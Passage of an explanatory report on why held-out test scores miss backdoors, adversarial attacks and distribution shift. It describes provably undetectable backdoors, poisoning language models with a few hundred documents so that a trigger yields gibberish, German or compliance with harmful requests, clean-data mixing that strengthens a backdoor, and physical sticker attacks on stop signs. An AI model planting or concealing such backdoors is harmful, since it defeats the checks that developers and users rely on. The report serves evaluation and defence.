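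Their first proof uses digital signatures and concerns testers who can run the model but not look inside it. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check. The dishonest trainer adds a checker to the model that treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the output. Otherwise the original model answers as usual.

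Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Both models will therefore almost certainly get the same score, however many held-out applications the bank collects. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help anyone make new ones. The proof works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This assumption is standard in cryptography.

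A tester who inspected this model might notice the signature checker, which the construction does not hide. The second proof covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used to set up the network. Detecting the tampering in one kind of network would require solving a lattice problem like those used in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In the other kind, it would require solving the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden group of points in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

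Developers usually adjust a network's random initial weights during training, and the second proof does not cover how this affects the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

Both proofs also assume that the attacker controls the training process. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less power. Kaneko has proved this for attacks in which the secret rule for recognising triggers enters the training only through the labels. If an attacker can install such a rule with 1,000 labelled examples, then the training procedure can learn it from 1,000 examples, and a defender with that many labelled examples can run the same procedure to learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked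 and resisted reconstruction.

However, the defender needs examples that contain the trigger and must know which ones they are. Such examples may turn up after an incident or when testers deliberately attack the model. An ordinary held-out set has none, so Kaneko's theorem is little help to a tester before the backdoor has been used.

Owners can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. This cancels the effect of small changes to an input. The method works only if the owner knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can make larger changes.

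### A few hundred documents

Language models learn from huge amounts of public text, and the risk of poisoning depends on how much of it an attacker has to control. Researchers had usually expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger training sets were harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to try to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

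The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). In those experiments, the poisoned examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

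On eight standard benchmarks, one backdoored model with 6.9 billion parameters scored between 1.0 points below and 0.6 points above the clean model. The largest difference was on LogiQA, a logic test. The researchers' score for the clean model on that test differed by 1.5 points from the score its developers had published, so rerunning the benchmark changed the result by more than the backdoor did.

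Testing phrases similar to the trigger may not reveal a backdoor either. Souly and colleagues tried this on another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Soon after the poisoning, some of the similar phrases also caused the switch. With further training on clean text, the model quickly stopped reacting to them but continued to respond to the real trigger, though less and less reliably.

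*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* similarly reports that poisoned fine-tuning data did not markedly lower the models' scores on medical benchmarks. The data did noticeably shift the models' weights, which might offer another way to detect the attack.

The behaviours Souly and colleagues studied, producing gibberish and switching language, are simple, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned documents. They also did not show that backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

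### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

A developer might test each batch of data before using it by training a small model on that batch alone and examining the result. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a batch can pass this check and still create a backdoor when the developer mixes it with clean data.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained any German, and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. It never answered in German. They then added up to 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. With all 100,000 added, the trained copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training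 for longer on the original 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect. It was already known that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data such as numbers.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In outline, suppose the language model can link German to the task of continuing lists of numbers, with weight a, or to the name Michael, with weight b. Every poisoned example contains both, so any weights with a + b = 1 fit the poisoned data, and training tends to put the weight on the task. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve lists of numbers, so no German appears in it. The clean examples show the same task without German, so fitting them as well requires a = 0. Then b must be 1, which makes the name a trigger for German.

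The effect also appeared in an image classifier. Clarke and colleagues trained a small model on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the model classified 9.8 percent of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, that share rose to 60.5 percent, while the model almost never classified unpatched digits as 7.

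Without the clean images, the model had seen the digits 0 to 4 only with the label 7, so it would presumably have failed an ordinary test on them. Adding the clean images corrected that visible error but strengthened the hidden one, which makes this example particularly difficult for held-out testing.

The effect requires clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones in task and format, and a minimum number of poisoned examples. The language models tested were also small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. But developers often combine data of the same kind from several suppliers, which could create the required resemblance unintentionally. Checking each supplier's data separately would miss the problem, and so would a held-out test of the final model if no test prompt mentioned Michael.

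### Looking inside the model

Because test scores reveal so little about backdoors, researchers have tried examining the finished model instead. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced plans for TrojAI, a programme to do this. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main detection methods.

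Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the tester has a set of reference models to compare with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Training the reference models can also take a lot of computation. NIST describes one detector that requires users to train thousands of them first.

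Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early version, uses held-out images to search for a pattern that reliably makes the model misclassify them. It adjusts the pattern step by step, so it doesn't need to try all 460,800 patches. Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew larger, but it takes a lot of computing. NIST adds that such methods generally assume a fixed pattern, which makes more abstract triggers hard to find.

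Neither method transferred easily between kinds of AI. A detector that worked on image models often failed on language models, and the research teams had to do substantial work to adapt it.

Detectors also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model trained on pictures of cows in fields, for example, may learn to associate cows with grass. TrojAI's researchers call such shortcuts "natural" trojans, and an attacker may be able to exploit them just like planted ones. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. NIST also cites a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use the model, because the weakness is there in either case.

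Removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. The methods TrojAI tried can reduce the danger, but some of the backdoor may remain. Testers can measure clean accuracy on held-out data to check that a repair has not harmed it, but this doesn't show whether the repair worked, because clean accuracy was normal while the backdoor was active.

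Triggers are hardest to detect in large language models, because these models accept a practically unlimited range of inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues write that this makes traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. They recommend that organisations vet where their data and models come from, filter inputs, and monitor models in use for unusual behaviour.

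## Why does held-out accuracy not show how a model handles inputs crafted by an adversary?

An attacker who cannot reach the training data can still alter the inputs a model receives after training. These altered inputs, called adversarial examples, need no backdoor trigger because they exploit weaknesses that models have even when nobody has tampered with their training. If the model classifies photographs, for example, a held-out test measures its accuracy only on unaltered ones, while an attacker can choose among all the possible changes to each photograph.

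### Expected error and adversarial error

A held-out test estimates a model's expected error:

expected error = E[1(f(x) ≠ y)]

Here x is an input, y its correct label and f(x) the model's output. The term 1(...) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over the population that the test inputs come from. (Researchers also call this "standard error", which has nothing to do with the measure of sampling noise.)

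An adversary may add an alteration δ to each input, chosen from a set S of permitted alterations. The model then fails on an input if any permitted alteration makes it wrong:

adversarial error = E[max over δ in S of 1(f(x + δ) ≠ y)]

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the same two formulas, but with a graded penalty instead of 0 or 1. They train a model by searching for an alteration of each training image that produces a high penalty, then adjusting the parameters to reduce that penalty. This method is called adversarial training.

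Robust accuracy is 1 minus the adversarial error. It can't exceed clean accuracy, because the permitted alterations in S include leaving the input unchanged. Suppose the truck model labels 1,880 of 2,000 photographs correctly, but an attacker could make it mislabel 1,500 of those with a permitted alteration to each. Its robust accuracy is 380/2,000, or 19 percent. Its held-out accuracy is 94 percent, and would still be 94 percent if the attacker couldn't make it mislabel any of them.

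Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each picture has 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 255, and researchers usually let the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps. That gives 17 options per value and up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of each picture, of which the held-out set contains one.

### Why random sampling misses the alterations

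Adding randomly altered pictures to a test set hardly helps show how a model handles crafted ones. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared crafted alterations with random noise on handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For one network, crafted alterations with an average size of 0.058, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, caused an error on every image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5 percent of the images. A network still classified 51 percent of the digits correctly when much heavier noise made them hardly readable.

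A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the total. The weights are all the same size, but some are positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the signs can shift every value in the direction that lowers the total, so that all the changes add up. If changes of the same size go up or down at random, most of them cancel out, and the total typically moves only 1/√3,072, or about 1/55, as far. If the model's answer flips once the total has moved a fifth as far as the attacker can move it, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that a random alteration flips the answer below 1 in 10²⁶.

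Real networks are more complicated than this, and researchers still disagree about why they are so easy to fool. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, those that can be written as fractions. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the comparison with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from all real numbers is practically never rational, so the classifier gets a perfect score on a random test set of any size. Yet every number in that set has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The analogy doesn't explain why a network would learn such a rule.

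Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli propose a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). They sampled images that a network assigned to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90 percent confidence, and estimated in how many independent directions those images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The network's "cat" region therefore extends in nearly every direction through the space of images, and a photograph of a truck is close to it. Most images in that region look like noise to a person, so they don't turn up in a test set of photographs.

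Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, as this explanation predicts. This is a correlation, and even the most robust networks had regions with about 250 dimensions.

### Clean and attacked accuracy of the same models

In an early benchmark by Mądry and colleagues, a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2 percent accuracy on clean images. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3 percent on clean images and 45.8 percent under the strongest attack they tried. Under weaker attacks, it reached 50.0 and 56.1 percent, so the result depends on how strong the attack is.

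The best results have improved a great deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has 93.6 percent accuracy on clean images and 75.28 percent under attack.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
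|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, reported by Salvatore and colleagues | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

All three rows allow changes of up to 8 steps per value, but the attack in the 2017 row is weaker than AutoAttack. The models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024 or earlier. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first on the same leaderboard, so 75 percent is roughly the leading result but may not be the exact record.

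Comparing models by their held-out accuracy can lead a buyer to choose one that fails under attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes a failure of adversarial training that has this effect. With changes of up to 12 steps, one fast training method produced a model with 80 percent accuracy on clean held-out images, the highest in the paper's table, but 0 percent under AutoAttack. Another method produced a model with 71 percent clean accuracy and 32 percent under attack.

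### The stop-sign experiment

Changes of a few brightness steps might not survive printing, weather and a moving camera. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues therefore put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They designed the stickers to look like graffiti or abstract art, which people tend to ignore, and to work from many distances and angles.

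The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built. The first had 91 percent accuracy on a test set of US road signs, and the second had 95.7 percent on a test set of mostly German signs. The second also correctly classified 99.4 percent of the researchers' 181 photographs of stop signs, so ordinary testing showed no problem with stop signs.

In the laboratory test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. In the drive-by test, they filmed it with a smartphone from a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame.

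| Classifier | Held-out accuracy | Attack success, laboratory | Attack success, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US signs | 91% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Mostly German signs | 95.7% | 80% | 87.5% |

An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the answer the researchers wanted, which was a speed limit of 45 for the first classifier and 80 for the second. In baseline tests, the US classifier recognised the sign every time when it had no stickers.

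The experiment was small, and the conditions favoured the attackers. They had full access to both models, and they cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random cropping, the success rates fell to 70 and 60 percent, although the classifiers still failed to recognise the stop sign in 90 and 100 percent of cases. A car must also find the sign in a larger scene before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply published the same year, argued that detectors, the programs that find the sign, resisted the attack. Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method fooled one of these detectors too.

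### Adding adversarial examples to the held-out set

If a held-out set of clean photographs gives no information about attacks, testers can add adversarial examples to it. The score then measures resistance to the attacks they included.

The simplest way to test models against an adversary is to store a collection of altered images and run every new model on it. This can make a model look much more robust than it is, because alterations crafted for one model often work less well on another. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 86.0 percent on images altered to fool a network with the same architecture but ordinary training. When they ran the same attack on the network itself, it scored 50.0 percent. Testers therefore need to craft new alterations for each model they test.

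Evaluators should also combine attacks image by image. If two attacks each leave a model with 80 percent accuracy but cause errors on entirely different images, an adversary who can use both would reduce its accuracy to 60 percent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends counting the most successful attack on each image for this reason.

Even the combined score is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because attacks can miss harmful alterations. The usual error bars don't account for these misses. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the standard error of the 75.28 percent result is about 0.4 points, but a better attack could lower the result by much more.

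### Adversaries who adapt

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one the attacker builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. If the developers then change the defence, testers need a new attack.

Researchers have often re-evaluated published defences with adaptive attacks, and the defences have done poorly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly show that most papers proposing defences are incorrect. The share of new defences that their own developers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

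Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested 13 defences that had passed peer review at leading machine learning conferences, chosen to cover different ideas. They defeated all 13, at least partly, even though almost all of the original papers had reported adaptive attacks. For most of the defences, they reduced accuracy under attack to that of a baseline model. They offered their results to the team behind each defence, and all but one replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

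The result means that developers are a poor source of evidence about their own defences, even when they seriously try to attack them. It doesn't mean that every defence fails, because the 13 defences were not a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have defeated all 13, and concluded that testers have to design attacks by hand for each defence.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) shows that software can do part of this work. Its tool searched for a suitable attack on each of 24 defences. For 10 of them, it found between 3.0 and 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. For the other 14, its attacks were of similar strength or stronger. A fixed set of attacks can thus estimate robustness fairly for some defences and badly overestimate it for others, and testers can't tell from the score alone which kind they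 have.

### What certified robustness guarantees

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof. For a particular input, the proof establishes that no alteration within a stated size can change the model's output. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the output is correct and such a proof exists. For the same model, inputs and set of alterations,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

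A new attack can lower the right-hand figure but not the left-hand one. A customer with both figures knows that the robust accuracy on those test inputs must lie between them.

The guarantee covers only the permitted alterations, which are often tiny. *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a certifiably robust image classifier and tests it against changes of up to 36/255, or about 0.14, measured as the straight-line distance between two images whose values run from 0 to 1. If an attacker spread that change evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each value would move by less than one brightness step. A sticker on a stop sign is far outside this limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that attackers have also beaten certified defences. If the proof is sound, they can do so only by breaking one of its conditions, such as the limit on the size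 of the change.

The National Academies committee adds that the methods that work apply only to rather restricted cases, tend to lower the model's performance, and often need an inordinate amount of computation. It also cites progress on certificates for patches, which cover any change within one bounded region of an image. Such changes are closer to a sticker, and the newer certified methods lose less accuracy.

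### How much access does an attacker need?

The committee found that existing research considers attacks requiring unimpeded access to the model, and that these are "unlikely to be practical with traditional protections and mitigations" on deployed Air Force systems (Finding 5-1). An adversary would first have to break into a protected network to obtain the model. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) at the US weapons laboratory Sandia similarly advise testers to choose attacks based on the access an adversary would have.

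The same chapter gives two reasons for caution. In a transfer attack, an attacker develops the attack on a model that is easier to obtain and then uses it on the protected one. An attacker can also use camouflage or other deception to change what a sensor records, which requires no access to the system.

Transfer attacks, which use inputs crafted for one model against another, are unreliable. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with images of digits, alterations crafted for one network fooled another between 2 and 87 percent of the time, depending on the pair. But *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that signs made without access to a commercial car's model consistently fooled the car on the road.

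The largest test on commercial cars gave a more mixed result. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four car models. They used attack methods from earlier papers and crafted stickers with publicly available sign-detection models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the papers that introduced the attacks. But some attacks succeeded every time against certain sign-recognition functions, in one case with a method whose original paper reported a transfer rate below 20 percent.

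Wang and colleagues think the average is low partly because the cars store a detected sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there were ten such moments and the attack had an independent 84.8 percent chance of succeeding at each, it would hide the sign only 0.848¹⁰, or about 19 percent, of the time. Storing signs also makes false ones more dangerous, because an attacker needs to succeed only once to make a car detect a sign that isn't there. Even with a 20 percent chance at each of the ten moments, this would work 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, of the time.

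These results support Finding 5-1 for the average attack. They are less reassuring about a determined adversary, who can try many attacks and use the two that work. How practical this is depends on how many attempts the adversary gets. Anyone can buy a car and experiment with it, but an adversary may have few chances to observe a military system's output. Researchers also disagree about whether attackers could rebuild a hidden model. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that attackers could closely approximate a car's model by reverse engineering, while Wang and colleagues write that there is no generally effective way to do this for commercial systems. The finding also depends on the network defences holding, and the committee says that testers cannot test for every possible breach.

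### Benchmarks and the price of robustness

The first claim in Finding 5-2 is that the benchmark datasets used in research are inadequate for simulating attacks in operation. The car tests support this. The published success rates were almost eight times what Wang and colleagues measured on commercial cars, so the benchmarks made these attacks look more dangerous than they were. Benchmarks can also make attacks look less dangerous than they are, because a limit of 8 brightness steps leaves out stickers, camouflage and anything else that visibly changes a scene.

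The committee also writes that performance often falls as robustness improves, and that nobody understands this trade-off, even on benchmarks. Bunzel has since measured it. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the adversarially trained models lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet (a large set of photographs), and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes). About half the comparisons used a similar design because no figure was available for the same one. Only two adversarially trained models did better than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points each.

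Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. If an adversary attacks a share q of the inputs, then

accuracy in use = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy under attack

In Bunzel's comparison of CIFAR-10 models, the best ordinary model has 99.5 percent accuracy on clean inputs. The most robust model has 93.6 percent accuracy on clean inputs and 75.28 percent under attack. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the robust model is the better choice once attacks make up more than about 7 percent of inputs. That threshold is lower if errors under attack do more harm than ordinary ones. No held-out test measures the share of inputs that are attacks, and an adversary can change it at will.

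Defences designed for known attacks can work against some novel ones, although Finding 5-2 also states, too sweepingly, that they do not. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against one kind of attack, and its accuracy was 45.8 percent against that attack and 46.8 percent against a different one. Both attacks had the same limit on the size of changes, however. When the researchers allowed larger changes, their digit classifier's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the training limit. A defence may therefore work against a new way of searching for the same changes but fail against changes of a new size or kind. The committee recommends research on both known and novel attacks under operational conditions. Red teams, which play the adversary in operational tests, can look for novel attacks.

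## Which changes of environment does a held-out test reveal, and which does it hide?

A model's accuracy can also fall without an attack, such as when winter comes, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a customer takes the model to another country. A held-out test can reveal the loss only if it includes the new conditions, which depends on what data developers collect and how they divide it between training and testing.

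### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be an input, y its correct answer, and P(x, y) the probability that the two occur together. This probability can be split into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

*Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of shift by the factor that changes. P(y | x) is the probability of answer y given input x, and P(x | y) is the probability of input x given answer y.

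An input shift, also known as covariate shift, changes which inputs occur but not the right answer to each:

P_use(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_use(y | x) = P_test(y | x)

Most of the National Academies' examples are input shifts. Besides missing cold-weather data and dirty sensors, the committee lists slow changes in the landscapes that satellites photograph and updates to sensor software. A truck in snow is still a truck, so a perfect model would still identify it correctly. Piratla explains that real models lose accuracy because they also learn features that only happen to accompany the right answer in the training data, such as the tarmac under the trucks.

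A label shift changes how common each answer is:

P_use(y) ≠ P_test(y), while P_use(x | y) = P_test(x | y)

Ecologists see this with camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) notes that the relative numbers of each species vary drastically from camera to camera, as do the lighting and background.

A concept shift changes the right answer itself:

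P_use(y | x) ≠ P_test(y | x), while P_use(x) = P_test(x)

In medicine, a new clinical procedure or a new definition of a disease can change which label is correct for the same input. Koh and colleagues also give an example from genetics, where a protein may bind to a stretch of DNA in one type of cell but not in another, so the same sequence has different correct labels.

Testers can calculate the effect of a pure label shift from an ordinary held-out test. Suppose again that 500 of the 2,000 test photographs show a truck, and that the model misses 20 trucks and raises 100 false alarms. It finds 96 percent of trucks, and 83 percent of its alarms are correct. If only one photograph in 100 shows a truck once the model is in use, 10,000 photographs contain 100 trucks, and the model finds 96 of them. It also raises about 660 false alarms on the other 9,900, so only 13 percent of its alarms are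 correct. Accuracy falls only from 94 to 93.4 percent.

For an input shift, testers can do a similar calculation if the test set contains enough of the affected inputs, as in the fog example. If it contains none, they can't, and repeating the test later doesn't help. The stored photographs come from a clean camera with the old software, so the model's score on them stays the same however dirty the camera gets.

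A concept shift makes the stored labels wrong. Suppose the customer decides that pickups now count as trucks, and 5 percent of the photographs show a pickup that the model labels "no truck". The model is still 94 percent accurate by the old labels, but it is 89 percent accurate by the new ones and fails the requirement. Testers will find this out only if they relabel the photographs.

### Splits by date, place and device

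The usual random split gives the training and test sets nearly the same mix of dates, places and devices, so the test cannot show how well the model performs on new ones.

The camera-trap data in *WILDS* consist of 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, or about 630 per camera. After a random split, almost every test photograph would come from a camera that also supplied training photographs. A model could then do well partly by learning each camera's background and which animals usually appear there. If developers hold out whole cameras instead, this knowledge does not help in the test.

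Koh and colleagues compared performance under familiar and new conditions on ten datasets. Five of them show how much the split can matter:

| Task | New in the test | Measure | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in photographs | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Predicting how molecules behave in laboratory tests | Molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
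| Classifying land use from satellite images | Years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Completing computer code | Software projects | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

(Macro F1 combines precision and recall and gives rare species the same weight as common ones. Average precision summarises precision at different levels of recall.)

The familiar score for molecules comes from a true random split. For animals, tumours and code, it comes from held-out examples from the same cameras, hospitals and projects as the training data. A model may score lower on new examples because they are harder. Wheat heads, for instance, are harder to count where the plants grow close together, whatever data the model learned from. For satellite images, the researchers therefore used the same recent images for both scores. Models trained partly on other recent images scored 48.6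 percent, and models trained only on images from before 2013 scored 32.3 percent. The first group's higher score shows that the recent images could be learned, so the drop comes from the shift.

The satellite data also show that reporting results separately for each subset doesn't always reveal a problem. The differences between world regions appeared only when the researchers tested on later years, so a tester who broke down the results by region but used images from the training years would have missed them.

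Other applications show similar gaps. *Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019) describes a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays well at one hospital but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. Piratla cites speech-recognition systems that got 4 percent of words wrong for American accents and 11 to 55 percent for Indian accents.

These figures don't show how much a typical change of environment lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues picked datasets with large drops. They left out several others they had examined, including product and restaurant reviews from later years, where many of the shifts lowered performance only slightly. The models are also from around 2020.

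A split by date, place or device can reveal only differences that exist in the data. If developers took all their photographs between May and September, they can train on the first three months and test on the last two, but neither part will show frost. To test the effect of a software update, they would need photographs from sensors running the old and new versions.

### Simulated weather and noise

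Testers who have no winter photographs can try to simulate them. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which alters the ImageNet validation images that researchers commonly use as a test set. It applies 15 corruptions, including snow, frost, fog, motion blur and electronic noise, each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of the test.

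They scored classifiers relative to AlexNet, an influential model from 2012. For each corruption, they added up a model's error rates at the five levels and divided the sum by AlexNet's. On clean images, AlexNet had an error rate of 43.5 percent and the newer ResNet-50 had one of 23.9 percent, so ResNet-50 made 55 percent as many errors. On corrupted images, it made 77 percent as many. Progress on the ordinary test carried over only partly to bad weather and poor image quality.

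*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports plain accuracies at the highest severity for ResNet-50 and for BiT, a larger model first trained on a much bigger collection of images.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 55.5% |
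| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |

BiT leads by about 10 points on clean images and by more than 35 on three of the four corruptions, a wider lead than anyone would have expected from the clean scores.

Simulated corruptions like those in ImageNet-C are easy to produce, and the labels stay valid because the objects in the images don't change. But simulated snow falls in front of an object without covering the ground around it. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that models can withstand artificial corruptions and still lose accuracy on images from another source. So although a poor result on ImageNet-C is a useful warning, a good result is weak evidence that a model will stay accurate in real winter conditions.

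### A second test set for ImageNet

Even a careful attempt to repeat a collection process can produce a noticeably different test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals. They used photographs from a similar period, searched for the same classes, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. They also repeated the collection process for CIFAR-10, with 2,000 new images.

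Every model tested did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. With 10,000 images, the sampling error is at most about one point, so chance cannot explain that drop.

The newest models gained slightly more accuracy on the new test images than on the old ones. They should have gained less if developers had tuned their models to the old images over the years. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models recovered almost exactly their original accuracy.

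Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that much of the drop came from how the new set had been matched to the old one. Recht and colleagues had matched the images by how often workers agreed that a photograph showed its class. Engstrom and colleagues remeasured this rate and corrected for statistical bias in the matching, which left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

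The correction makes the models look better but also shows how much a held-out score depends on the way people filter photographs. The truck model passes its requirement by four points, and a slightly different filter could eliminate that margin even if the weather, the camera and the trucks stayed the same.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the developers' data but not in other conditions where the model has to work. In a well-known story, a team trains a model to recognise tanks in a forest. The model does well on held-out photographs but no better than chance in the field, because the team had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on clear ones. The story's origin is doubtful, and Piratla, who retells it, cites only a blog post.

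D'Amour and colleagues cite a better-documented case, a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around spots they already thought were cancerous, so the marks helped the model on held-out images. The marks would be missing if the model examined patients before a doctor did.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how a shortcut can make the worse model look better. Each example has a shape, which is related to the right answer in all conditions, and a colour, which matches the answer 98 percent of the time in training but only 2 percent of the time after the shift. A model that could use both features reached nearly 99 percent accuracy on the training data and 14 percent after the shift. A model restricted to shape scored about 85 percent in both cases. In a randomly held-out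 set, colour would match the answer about as often as in training, so a tester relying on that set's score would choose the model that fails after the shift.

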